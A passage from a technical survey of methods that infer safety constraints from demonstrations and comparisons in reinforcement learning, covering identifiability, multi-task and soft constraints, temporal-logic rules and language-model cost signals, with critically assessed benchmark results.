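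A learner that knows r and wants to infer the cost can rearrange the equation to solve for it. Even if the learner had the expert's exact policy, it could determine the weighted cost only up to a deposit. If the expert never uses up its budget, ξ is zero, and the demonstrations show only one thing about the cost, which is that it allowed the expert's own behaviour.

A deposit is harmless in the building where the learner inferred it. If someone moves the doors, the agent may start paying deposits that it never gets back. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the inferred rewards are certain to give the right behaviour under all small changes to the dynamics and all new budgets only if every reward that fits equals the true one plus a constant. The proof requires four conditions:

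- Some policy must satisfy every constraint with room to spare.
- The true reward must be among the candidates.
- Each reward must have a single best policy, which the entropy bonus guarantees.
- The bonus must be strong enough that the expert sometimes takes every available action.

When the learner may consider any reward at all and there is more than one state, the rewards that fit the demonstrations always differ by more than a constant. The designer can fix this by restricting the candidate rewards so that no combination of them reproduces a potential-shaping term or a constraint's cost. The designer can check this condition in advance, but only if they know the dynamics and the constraint costs.

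Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 squares with two restricted areas, giving the learner the expert's exact behaviour instead of a sample. They then removed the restrictions and let an agent plan with each inferred reward. When the learner knew the constraints and could place rewards only on the 20 boundary squares, the agent behaved almost exactly like an expert without restrictions. When the learner knew the constraints but could place rewards anywhere, the agent spent about 1% of its time differently. A learner that ignored the constraints and could place rewards anywhere built the restrictions into the reward, so its behaviour came within 0.5% of the expert's under the original restrictions but differed by 14% once they were removed.

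### Several tasks, one rule

A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of different tasks to narrow down the constraint those tasks share.

They first describe constraint inference on a single task as a game. One player chooses a policy π and the other chooses a constraint c. With J(π, x) for the expected total of x under policy π, and π_E for the expert, the game is

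max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

In each round, the policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current c is no more than the expert's. The constraint player then picks the c that makes all the policies so far most costly relative to the expert. A regularising term keeps c from changing sharply between rounds.

If the true constraint is among the candidates, one of the constraints found this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This guarantee covers behaviour on the demonstrated task, but the inferred constraint may still forbid too many states. Kim and colleagues point out that the entropy bonus used in training makes this likely. The bonus gives the policy some chance of reaching every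 state it physically can, so the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit.

When there are several tasks, each has its own reward, policy and multiplier λ, but all share one constraint. The learner considers only constraints under which every expert stays within budget. On the 7 × 7 grid from the previous section, one expert's route left 31 safe squares wrongly forbidden. A second expert's route between the other two corners could show that up to 12 of them are safe. Squares that no expert has a reason to cross would remain in doubt.

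Identifying the constraint with certainty takes a very large number of tasks. Kim and colleagues calculate that it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 196 for a 7 × 7 grid with four actions. Each expert must also be optimal and held back by the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result suggests that even this count is optimistic. In their discounted setting, adding a deposit to the cost changes every policy's total cost by the same amount, so no number of tasks with the same dynamics can reveal the deposit.

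Kim and colleagues therefore call recovery of the true constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems and aim for safe behaviour on new tasks instead. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number of tasks their method needs grows with the square of the episode length but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so the agent could still behave unsafely on a rare task.

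They contrast their approach with one by David Lindner and colleagues, also from 2023, which treats everything unseen as unsafe and restricts the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. That method doesn't require knowledge of the reward, but the agent can't do anything the experts haven't already done.

### Ten goals in one maze

The main experiment uses a four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it can walk through. Each step inside a wall incurs a cost of 1, which the learner never receives. Each of the ten tasks leads from one of two starting points on the left to a square in the rightmost column. The experts are agents trained on the true cost, as in the 2022 benchmark. The learned constraint depends on the robot's position.

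The learner inferred false walls from the demonstrations of one task, and these walls would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum also gave poor maps. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the real walls.

Kim and colleagues also report that the robot matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks after only one round of constraint learning. But in every round they first trained the policy to copy the demonstrations, so this match is weaker evidence that the learner found the rule than the map of the walls is. They compared the maps by eye, however. All ten tasks supplied training data, so the maze experiment doesn't test their guarantee for new tasks.

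In a simpler experiment, the learner had to find a speed limit of 0.75 or a diagonal boundary from a single task. It recovered both when Kim and colleagues allowed only linear functions of the relevant variable, which revealed most of the answer. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact constraint, but its policy still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

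### Is the multiplier worth keeping?

Hugessen and colleagues drop λ and learn a single penalty function, and this simpler method generally did better than MECL on the benchmark's robots. The blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* explains why they simplified it. Standard ICRL solves a constrained problem inside a loop of inverse reinforcement learning, and the resulting three levels of optimisation may be harder than the reward-learning problem that ICRL was supposed to simplify.

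The simplification causes a problem when the task changes. In the two-action example, the multiplier that enforces the limit is 0.90 when the second action earns 2, 1.90 when it earns 3, and zero when it earns 1. A Lagrangian method finds the new value automatically, while a fixed penalty stays at 0.90. Kim and colleagues note that their method scales the constraint separately for each task, and that this is why plain inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled demonstrations isn't enough.

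How much this matters depends on the rule. If the budget is zero, any large enough penalty will deter violations on every task, so its exact value matters little. The benchmark's five robots all have zero-budget rules that forbid one side of a line, so those tests can't show what is lost by dropping the multiplier. A rule with a positive budget, such as the 25 unsafe steps per episode in Safety Gym, would be a much harder test.

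Yue and colleagues (2025), who include three of the benchmark's five creators, ask whether a classic reward-inference algorithm could handle constraints by including them in the reward. They report that this approach is simpler but generalises less well, which agrees with the arithmetic of the example. This finding doesn't contradict Hugessen and colleagues' results, which come from the original tasks.

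### Caution without a constraint

Anwar and colleagues' method multiplies the values of the steps in a trajectory, so a single unfamiliar step can make the whole trajectory look forbidden. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) attributes overcautious behaviour to this and proposes SafeQIL, which evaluates each step separately so that an agent can learn to return to safety after a doubtful step.

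SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations, rather than inferring a constraint. The agent learns from the ordinary reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it receives log φ instead, the same kind of penalty that GACL uses. SafeQIL also pushes an unfamiliar state's Q-value, the estimate of all future reward, below that of a similar demonstrated state.

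The tests use four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with 40 demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard. Human demonstrations are an improvement on the trained experts of earlier benchmarks. The table gives average reward, then average cost, per episode over three training runs. SAC, the standard algorithm on which SafeQIL is built, does not account for the constraint here.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | GAIL with SAC | SAC | People |
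|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL has a lower cost than SAC on every task. On Circle, however, VICRL earns almost the same reward as SafeQIL at less than a fifth of the cost. On Button and Push, SafeQIL's reward is negative, so it avoids some of the hazards without doing much of the task. The people had no cost and earned far more reward on both tasks, so it is possible to avoid the hazards and still earn reward.

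On Goal, an inferred constraint also failed by restricting too little rather than too much. With one of its two settings, Anwar and colleagues' method had a reward of 23.2 and a cost of 63. Plain PPO with the same settings had a reward of 23.6 and a cost of 61, so the inferred constraint had practically no effect on the agent.

The tests of individual components are harder to interpret. Without the limit on Q-values, SafeQIL's average cost on Goal fell from 34 to 29, but the spread between runs grew from 2.7 to 14. The limit seems to make training more consistent rather than safer on average, though three runs are too few to be sure. The experimenters also tuned the methods' settings for a good balance between reward and true cost.

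All of this evidence concerns behaviour. SafeQIL produces no separate constraint to compare with the true one or give to another robot. Its Q-values combine safety with the reward of one task, so a new task would require new training.

### Imagining better trajectories

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) does infer a constraint. Its method, CF-KKT, revives the idea of Chou and colleagues that a better route the expert passed up is probably forbidden. Glen Chou is an author of both papers. The 2018 algorithm needed an exact description of how the robot moves, whereas CF-KKT learns an approximate model from the demonstrations. It works as follows:

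1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random changes to the actions, 64 times over.
2. Use the learned model to predict where each altered sequence would lead.
3. Keep the sequences whose predicted reward, including the estimated value of where they end, is higher than the expert's.
4. Train the constraint network to give these sequences a high average cost.

A second part of the training uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. If the expert didn't make a small change that would have increased the reward, the constraint must have prevented it. Without the terms for the robot's dynamics, the condition is ∇r = λ∇c, where λ can be positive only at the boundary of the forbidden region.

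CF-KKT rejects only sequences that beat the expert, so an equally good safe route, like route C in the three-route example, does not lead it to add a constraint. This is an advantage over the maximum-entropy methods. But the proof behind the method's third step assumes a perfect expert, an exact model and exact values, and even then it shows only that at least one step in the sequence is forbidden. The method's fourth step raises the average over every step in the sequence, so it can also penalise safe steps before a violation.

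In the first experiment, the form of the rule is given and only one number has to be estimated. The estimate comes from applying the KKT conditions to one demonstration, without the neural constraint network. On the benchmark's HalfCheetah, the estimated boundary was −2.98 against a true −3. On Ant it was −2.05. The HalfCheetah demonstration probably came close to the boundary, because the KKT conditions can't locate a limit that the expert never reaches.

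### A map that is always the same size

The second experiment tests the constraint itself in four two-dimensional mazes with forbidden regions of different shapes. The main baseline, ICSDICE, is the 2024 method for learning constraints from offline recordings. A second baseline, SMODICE, is an imitation method whose scores the experimenters converted into a map. Both baselines received extra trajectories that could include violations, while CF-KKT received only safe ones.

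The score is intersection over union, the area that both the inferred and true maps mark as forbidden divided by the area that at least one of them marks. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE 0.43 and SMODICE 0.38. If the inferred and true regions were the same size, these scores would mean that about 83%, 60% and 55% of the inferred region was correct.

This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but it doesn't test whether a constraint forbids too much. Because the methods use different scales, the experimenters marked the 15% of positions with the highest cost as forbidden for every method. A network that classified almost the entire maze as forbidden would still produce a map with only 15% of it marked. Someone who didn't know the true constraint would also have no way to choose that percentage.

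In a planning test, a planner used each map to find a route to the goal from 20 starting points, and a controller then followed that route. The agent spent between 14% and 21% of its time in the forbidden region with ICSDICE's maps, compared with 4% to 9% with CF-KKT's. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because the controller cut corners. On the Wide and Zigzag mazes, agents using CF-KKT's maps reached the goal from about 18 and 19 of the 20 starting points, so the maps had rarely closed off every route.

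For the five simulated robots, the paper reports only behaviour. The table shows the average number of violations in 1,000 steps over ten training runs.

| Task | What the rule limits | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | combined joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
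| Walker_ls | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT has fewer violations on all five tasks, but on HalfCheetah and Walker_ls its policy still breaks the rule in more than 5% of steps. On Walker_ls, SMODICE breaks it about half as often as CF-KKT but earns much less reward. The title's "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. The policies train on 200,000 additional steps from recordings that may contain violations, after the learned constraint filters out the steps it marks as unsafe.

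CF-KKT also depends heavily on knowing the reward. Violations on BlockedAnt rose from 15 to 89 when the exact reward formula was replaced with a neural network trained to predict the reward. Training the network to also match the slope of the true reward reduced violations to 67, but this requires the true reward's formula, which a learner with an unknown reward wouldn't have.

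## Soft limits, mixed experts and rules about order, 2022 to 2026

In most of the demonstration tests described so far, the experts never break the rule, all experts follow the same rule, and whether a step is safe depends only on the agent's current state and action. Many real rules don't fit these assumptions. A company may limit the average energy its robots use per trip, trucks keep a longer distance than cars, and a mobile robot may cross a road only after the light has turned green. Later studies dropped these simplifications one at a time.

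### Limits that hold on average

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2023) infers rules with a positive budget, such as "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Because the constraint is soft, a robot can use 5 units on one trip if it uses 1 on the next. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search can't learn such a rule because it never forbids a state that an expert has visited.

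The method alternates between two steps. With J(π, c) for the expected total cost of policy π under constraint c, and d for the budget, it works as follows:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost under the current c is at most d, and add it to a list.
2. Choose the c that makes the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping J(π_E, c) ≤ d for the expert's policy π_E.

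Each round pushes the learner's policies over budget unless they behave like the expert. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the expert's if rewards are never negative, the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. But the proof guarantees nothing about the rule. It uses a cost proportional to the reward,

c(s, a) = r(s, a) × d / J(π_E, r),

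under which the expert uses up exactly its budget and every policy that earns more exceeds it. "Don't earn more than the expert did" therefore always explains the demonstrations, whatever the true constraint is.

The implemented algorithm differs from the one in the proof. It raises the average cost of the listed policies instead of the lowest, so the proof's guarantee no longer applies, and it gives more weight to trajectories that don't resemble the expert's. It also replaces the Lagrangian multiplier in the second step with a fixed penalty because the multiplier made training oscillate.

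Gaurav and colleagues tested the method on two 7 × 7 grids with forbidden squares, two tasks with a cart that balances a pole, and the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah. In one cart task, the cart must stay to the right of a line. In the other, it must not move right in one zone or left in another. The robots must stay in front of x = −1, a stricter limit than the −3 in Anwar and colleagues' experiments.

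The table shows two scores, averaged over five training runs. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the true and the learned cost function. Behaviour mismatch measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the expert's. Both are zero for a perfect learner. Each cell lists the scores for the adapted GAIL, Anwar and colleagues' method and the new method, in that order.

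| Task | Constraint error | Behaviour mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 / 0.11 / 0.08 | 1.76 / 1.73 / 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.04 | 1.29 / 2.15 / 1.26 |
| Cart, stay right | 0.12 / 0.21 / 0.02 | 1.80 / 12.32 / 1.63 |
| Cart, two zones | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.08 | 7.23 / 13.21 / 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 / 0.41 / 0.07 | 8.02 / 9.50 / 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 / 0.35 / 0.05 | 14.38 / 7.50 / 10.16 |

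The 2022 benchmark lacked the first score. On a grid of 49 squares, an error of 0.08 is equivalent to about four completely wrong squares, and 0.31 to about 15. The new method has the lowest constraint error on all six tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's behaviour better, even though its constraint error was seven times as large. That lead may be due to chance, because the behaviour results varied a lot between runs, but measuring only behaviour would have favoured the worse constraint.

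The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its learner receives the experts' budget. In the first cart task this budget is 50, so the expert may spend at least 50 of its 200 steps on the wrong side of the line. Anwar and colleagues' method assumes a budget near zero, so it has to treat those steps as evidence that the wrong side is safe.

Gaurav and colleagues argue that fixing the budget in advance loses no generality, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the rule unchanged. This holds if the learned cost can take any value, but their network limits it to between 0 and 1. When they raised the budget on the grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the learned constraint covered more squares and became less accurate. Someone with only recordings would have to guess the budget.

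### Learning from recorded traffic

Another test used 100 trajectories of real traffic from the HighD dataset, for which nobody knows the true constraint. All three methods inferred that the gap to the car in front should grow with speed. At 20 m/s, the required gap was 60 to 80 metres, measured between the centres of the cars. At 40 m/s, it was 125 to 150 metres under the new method and 160 to 180 metres under the other two.

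A gap that grows with speed is a more realistic rule than the fixed 20 metres in the 2022 benchmark. But these gaps are 3 to 4.5 seconds long, well above the commonly advised two seconds. The drivers may have been cautious, or the methods may have marked short gaps as unsafe because such gaps were rare in the data. Gaurav and colleagues judge the constraints by whether they look plausible and whether they permit what the drivers did. Their own method did better on the second test.

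In another experiment, the methods were trained on 1,000 lane changes from a second dataset, ExiD, all without other vehicles nearby. The new method inferred that a car far from its target lane should move sideways only towards that lane, while a car close to it may move either way. The other two methods found no usable constraint. It is unclear whether the inferred constraint is a safety rule, since a car has to move towards a lane to reach it.

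### One constraint for each kind of expert

If trucks keep 40 metres from the vehicle in front and cars keep 20, the combined recordings contain many gaps of 25 metres. A learner that assumes a single rule will then treat 25 metres as safe for trucks. Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, instead infer a separate constraint for each type of expert. The recordings don't say which type produced them. The algorithm, MMICRL, repeats three steps:

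1. Estimate how often each type of agent visits each state and takes each action, then assign every demonstration to the type that makes it most probable.
2. Infer one constraint per type from the demonstrations assigned to it, much as Anwar and colleagues do.
3. Train one policy per type under its constraint, with a bonus for situations that are typical of that type and not of the others.

The first step uses whole trajectories because a truck and a car behave alike most of the time. Suppose each time step of a recording is 1.2 times as probable for a truck as for a car. A single time step then barely distinguishes the two, but 50 together are 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as probable for a truck. This calculation treats the time steps as independent, but consecutive moments of a drive are nearly identical, so the real evidence is much weaker.

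On four 7 × 7 grids with two or three types of expert, MMICRL produced routes close to those of every type, while methods that assume one constraint reproduced only one kind of route. Qiao and colleagues also used four simulated robots, each with two types of expert that had opposite forbidden zones. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, one type had to avoid x ≤ −3 and the other x ≥ 3. The limits were ±0.01 for Swimmer and ±0.1 for Walker. The table compares MMICRL with Anwar and colleagues' method, which learns a single constraint. Each cell gives both types' results, averaged over three training runs.

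| Robot | Violation rate, one constraint | Violation rate, MMICRL | Feasible reward, one constraint | Feasible reward, MMICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 49 / 3,450 | 6,120 / 3,060 |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% | 18,000 / 3,310 | 21,300 / 21,700 |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% | 201 / 1 | 407 / 648 |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% | 26 / 73 | 898 / 1,530 |

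A single constraint could hardly have worked here, because the demonstrations cover both sides and each side is forbidden to one type of expert. The two types are also easy to tell apart, since one runs forwards and the other backwards. MMICRL still often violated the constraints on Swimmer and Walker, where the forbidden zones start much closer to the centre.

In a further test, Qiao and colleagues assigned 20% of the demonstrations to the wrong type in the first round. This had little effect on the final results, because the algorithm sorts the demonstrations again in every round.

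Drives are harder to sort by driver type in the highway task. One type keeps at least 20 metres from other cars and the other at least 40, so a drive with gaps of 50 metres fits both. In all four settings tested, the first learned policy stayed above 20 metres and the second mostly above 40. Qiao and colleagues call these results preliminary and report the distances only as plots.

### One constraint, different tastes

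MMICRL models all experts as having the same reward and differing only in their constraints. But two drivers who obey the same speed limit may still choose different roads, one the shortest and the other the prettiest. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) therefore assume the opposite, that the experts share one constraint and differ only in their preferences.

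MOCI doesn't need to be given the reward. It assumes that each type of expert k values a step as a weighted sum of the square's features, such as grass or rock, with its own weights w_k. It estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type, then adjusts the weights to fit. It also searches greedily for forbidden squares, as Scobee and Sastry did, but scores each candidate by how much it improves the likelihood of all the demonstrations.

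The test environment is a small grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground, where water is forbidden. One type of expert likes grass and the other likes rocks. The learner receives ten unlabelled demonstrations from each type, shuffled together. On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's constraint error was 0.027, which is less than one wrong square out of 25. The error was 0.25 (about six squares) for the maximum-likelihood method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 (about nine squares) for Anwar and colleagues' method.

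MOCI's large lead must come mostly from something other than separating the experts, perhaps from fitting the reward to the data instead of fixing it beforehand. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on the mixed demonstrations but set it to assume only one type of expert. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, the constraint error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a difference far smaller than the variation between sets. Assuming two types also raised the average log-likelihood by only 0.033 per demonstration, which makes 20 demonstrations about twice as probable.

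The grid also makes it hard to distinguish a constraint from a preference. Both types of expert cannot enter water and also dislike it, so a strong enough dislike would explain their routes without any constraint. MOCI marked some safe squares as forbidden because neither type had gone there, and Shah and colleagues describe the threshold for adding a constraint as the most critical setting. The user must choose the number of expert types in advance.

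### Rules that depend on the past

All the constraints so far assign a cost to a state and an action. This can't express a rule about order, like HazardWorld's sequential sentences. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, infer such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example,

(distance to blue > 0.25) U (distance to green < 0.08)

means that the agent must stay more than 0.25 from the blue region until it comes within 0.08 of the green one. The U stands for "until". Other operators express "always", "eventually" and "next".

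Writing a rule in this notation requires choices that ordinary language leaves open. In its standard meaning, "until" requires the second event to happen, so an agent that never goes near blue or green breaks the formula, although most people would say it had obeyed "don't go near blue before you've been to green". A related operator, "release", covers cases where the second event may never happen.

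A formula also gives a number, called its robustness, for how clearly a trajectory satisfies it. For the rule "always stay more than 0.2 from red", a trajectory with distances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.4 has margins of 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.2. The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin, here −0.05, so the trajectory breaks the rule by a small amount.

### Breeding formulas

The number of possible formulas is enormous, and the learner can't improve a formula by small continuous adjustments as it would a neural network. Cho and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts from a population of simple formulas and some random extensions of them, then repeats the following steps:

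1. Fit the numerical thresholds in each formula.
2. Score the formula by the share of the learner's earlier trajectories that violate it. The score is zero if any expert demonstration violates it.
3. Keep the best formulas, with a penalty for long ones.
4. Create new formulas by swapping parts between two of them, or by replacing, removing or inserting an operator.

A policy then trains under the best formula, and its trajectories are added to the set that the next formula should reject. Kim and colleagues proposed the same game between a policy player and a constraint player, but with cost functions instead of formulas.

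Training the policy is difficult because a trajectory must end before anyone can tell whether it obeyed the formula. Cho and colleagues add a memory to the agent's state to record which parts of the formula have already come true. They also spread the cost of a violation evenly over the trajectory's steps, so that an ordinary Lagrangian method can use it.

The ILCL experiments used three tasks with four true constraints. In the navigation task, a point moves among coloured regions. In the wiping task, a roller presses on a surface between two points. In the third, a gripper inserts a thin peg into a shallow hole. The table includes one learned formula for each constraint. It also shows violations of the true constraint by trajectories that obeyed the learned formula, and rewards relative to the expert's.

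| True constraint | Demonstrations | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Press firmly between the two points and don't touch the surface elsewhere | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Keep the peg touching the hole once it tilts, and touching the gripper until it is in | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

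This score is unusually informative because Cho and colleagues left out trajectories that broke the learned formula, so any remaining violations come from the formula itself and not from policy training. A formula that forbids too much would show up in the reward column. Readers can also compare the learned formulas with the true ones. For the first constraint, the learned thresholds were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, and the true ones were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. The formula for visiting three regions in order has a loophole, because an agent that starts inside the red region satisfies it immediately. However, Cho and colleagues present these four formulas as examples, and other training runs may have produced worse ones.

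### New surfaces and steeper holes

Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with five other methods, including those by Anwar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. They then trained new policies under the learned constraints in unfamiliar environments: a larger workspace with different regions, wavy surfaces instead of flat ones, and holes tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10°.

ILCL had the lowest violation rates in both familiar and unfamiliar environments. In the unfamiliar ones, the other methods violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of trajectories. The only exception was an imitation method that often got stuck at the starting point in the wiping task.

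The comparison with Anwar and colleagues' method is a poor test of how well that method infers constraints. Its cost function depends only on the current state and action, so it can't represent "avoid blue until green". When experts enter the blue region after reaching green, the method treats this as evidence that blue is safe, and it can't record that blue was unsafe earlier. A fairer comparison would have given the method the same memory of past events as ILCL's own policy.

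ILCL's policies also broke the peg rule in 63.3% of trajectories with the steeper holes. Cho and colleagues say this is because a single bad step counts as a violation of the whole trajectory, and because the Lagrangian method trades some safety for reward. The example formula for this task fits that explanation, since only 11.2% of the trajectories that obeyed it broke the true rule. If that formula is typical, the agent had learned the rule fairly well but often failed to follow it.

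Cho and colleagues had a real robot arm insert pegs into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°, using a formula learned in simulation. Each experiment required four hours of further training. The insertions succeeded, but the paper reports no violation rates for them.

### Judging trajectories instead of demonstrating them

All these methods need someone who can do the task well. It is often easier to say which of two attempts was safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from such comparisons, together with a label for each trajectory that says whether it was safe. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options:

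P(τ₁ is judged safer than τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂))),

where C(τ) is the learned total cost of a trajectory. The training also pushes C below zero for safe trajectories and above zero for unsafe ones. The labels thus contain the budget, which the learner in Gaurav and colleagues' experiments had to know in advance.

The constraint limits the average cost, so ranking the trajectories correctly isn't enough. In an invented example, five trajectories have true costs of 5, 10, 15, 18 and 102, and the budget is 20. Only the last is unsafe, but the average is 30, so the policy is over budget. The learned costs might be −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 4.5. Every comparison and label is then right, but the average is −0.1, so the policy appears safe. Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because one accident often leads to others, which gives a few trajectories very high costs.

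Their method, PbCRL, requires unsafe trajectories to score above a margin δ instead of above zero. With δ = 1, the last cost in the example might rise from 4.5 to 5.5, which brings the average to +0.1 and reveals the problem. Li and colleagues prove that the margin raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, but not that the increase is the right size. In their tests, a margin of 2 made the agent too cautious. They choose the margin's starting value by hand and adjust it during policy training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labels.

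The PbCRL experiments used six tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with 20,000 queries per task. The table gives average reward, then average true cost, over five training runs for the three navigation tasks.

| Task (budget) | Agent with the true cost | PbCRL | Standard preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
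| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

PbCRL stayed within the budget on all six tasks. The standard model exceeded it on five, but on the sixth, the walking robot Walker2d, it stayed within the budget and earned more reward than PbCRL. On Button, the standard model's predictions were slightly more accurate than PbCRL's, at 82% against 80%, yet its agent went well over budget. Prediction accuracy, like matching the expert's behaviour, is therefore an unreliable test of a learned constraint.

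Comparisons provide evidence that demonstrations can't, because they include unsafe trajectories as well as safe ones that no expert would choose. With the unsafe trajectories, the learner doesn't have to guess what lies outside the region experts visit, and the safe ones should help it avoid inferring constraints that are too broad. The learner also doesn't need the reward to infer the cost, provided the person comparing trajectories can ignore how well the agent did the task.

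The robot experiments don't show whether people can do this, because a program answered all 20,000 queries using the true cost and the budget. It made no mistakes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes error-free feedback. Most of the trajectories also came from an agent trained on the true cost. A person who needed ten seconds per query would spend about 56 hours on one task, so the claim that comparisons take less effort than demonstrations remains open. The people who recorded demonstrations for SafeQIL supplied only 40 per task.

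Li and colleagues used human judgements only in a small test, in which they trained a language model on a public set of answers that people had compared for harmlessness. Another language model preferred PbCRL's answers on harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the standard preference model. Nobody knows the true constraint behind those human judgements, so this test can't show whether PbCRL recovered it.

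## Language models in place of the cost signal, 2022 to 2024

POLCO's interpreter had to learn what words like "lava" and "twice" mean from HazardWorld's training sentences, with answers that the researchers calculated from the true constraint. Pre-trained language models could remove some of that work because they have already learned from very large collections of text, and so already connect "molten rock" with "lava". Such a model might detect that a description of what the agent just did matches something the user prohibited, and the match could serve as the cost.

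In 2024, two groups tried using language models in place of the cost signal on tasks adapted from HazardWorld and Safety-Gymnasium. They used models that were standard at the time, mainly BERT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models are much stronger, so failures caused by a model misunderstanding a sentence may no longer occur, but problems in the design of the tests remain.

### Hazards in text games

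In a text game, the agent reads a description of its surroundings, which a rule can be matched against, and replies with a command such as "open the cupboard". *SCERL* (Hoang, Ratnakar and colleagues, 2022) introduced 20 such games with new logical rules that represent physical hazards. It also added monitoring of safety violations and a generator for further games, with measures of each game's difficulty and type of safety problem. *SCERL* lists three types: negative side effects (harm done on the way to a goal), safe exploration (avoiding harm while still learning) and scalable oversight (behaving well when supervision is scarce).

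The monitoring gives researchers a count of violations for scoring. Their summary of the benchmark leaves open whether the agent also receives this count, reads the rule, or has to infer from a sentence about a smoking pan that something is wrong. In a March 2026 letter about an IBM application, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Textually Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a US patent examiner cites the SCERL paper for constraints in text form and adds that "constraint costs or penalty scores can be utilized". If so, an agent could learn to behave safely in these games from the penalties alone. But the examiner was looking for earlier work that anticipated IBM's claims, and often cites SCERL and HazardWorld together for a single point, so the letter is weak evidence about how SCERL works.

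The IBM application proposes to get safety rules from general knowledge, so that nobody has to state a rule for each particular object. Its system compares the attributes of nearby objects with entries in a network of safety concepts. When an attribute is close in meaning to an entry, the system uses a word with the opposite meaning to form a hint for the agent. In an invented example, a stove that is "on" might lead to the hint "off".

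### A similarity score as the cost

Lou, Zhang and colleagues use closeness in meaning to replace the cost itself. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in 2024. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the user's sentence as a short, plain constraint.
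2. A small model from the BERT family turns the short version into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A program describes the agent's current observation and action in words by filling in a template, and the BERT model embeds this description too.
4. The predicted cost is 1 if the two embeddings are similar enough, and 0 otherwise.

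With h_c for the constraint's embedding and h_o for the description's, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(h_c, h_o) = (h_c · h_o) / (|h_c| |h_o|).

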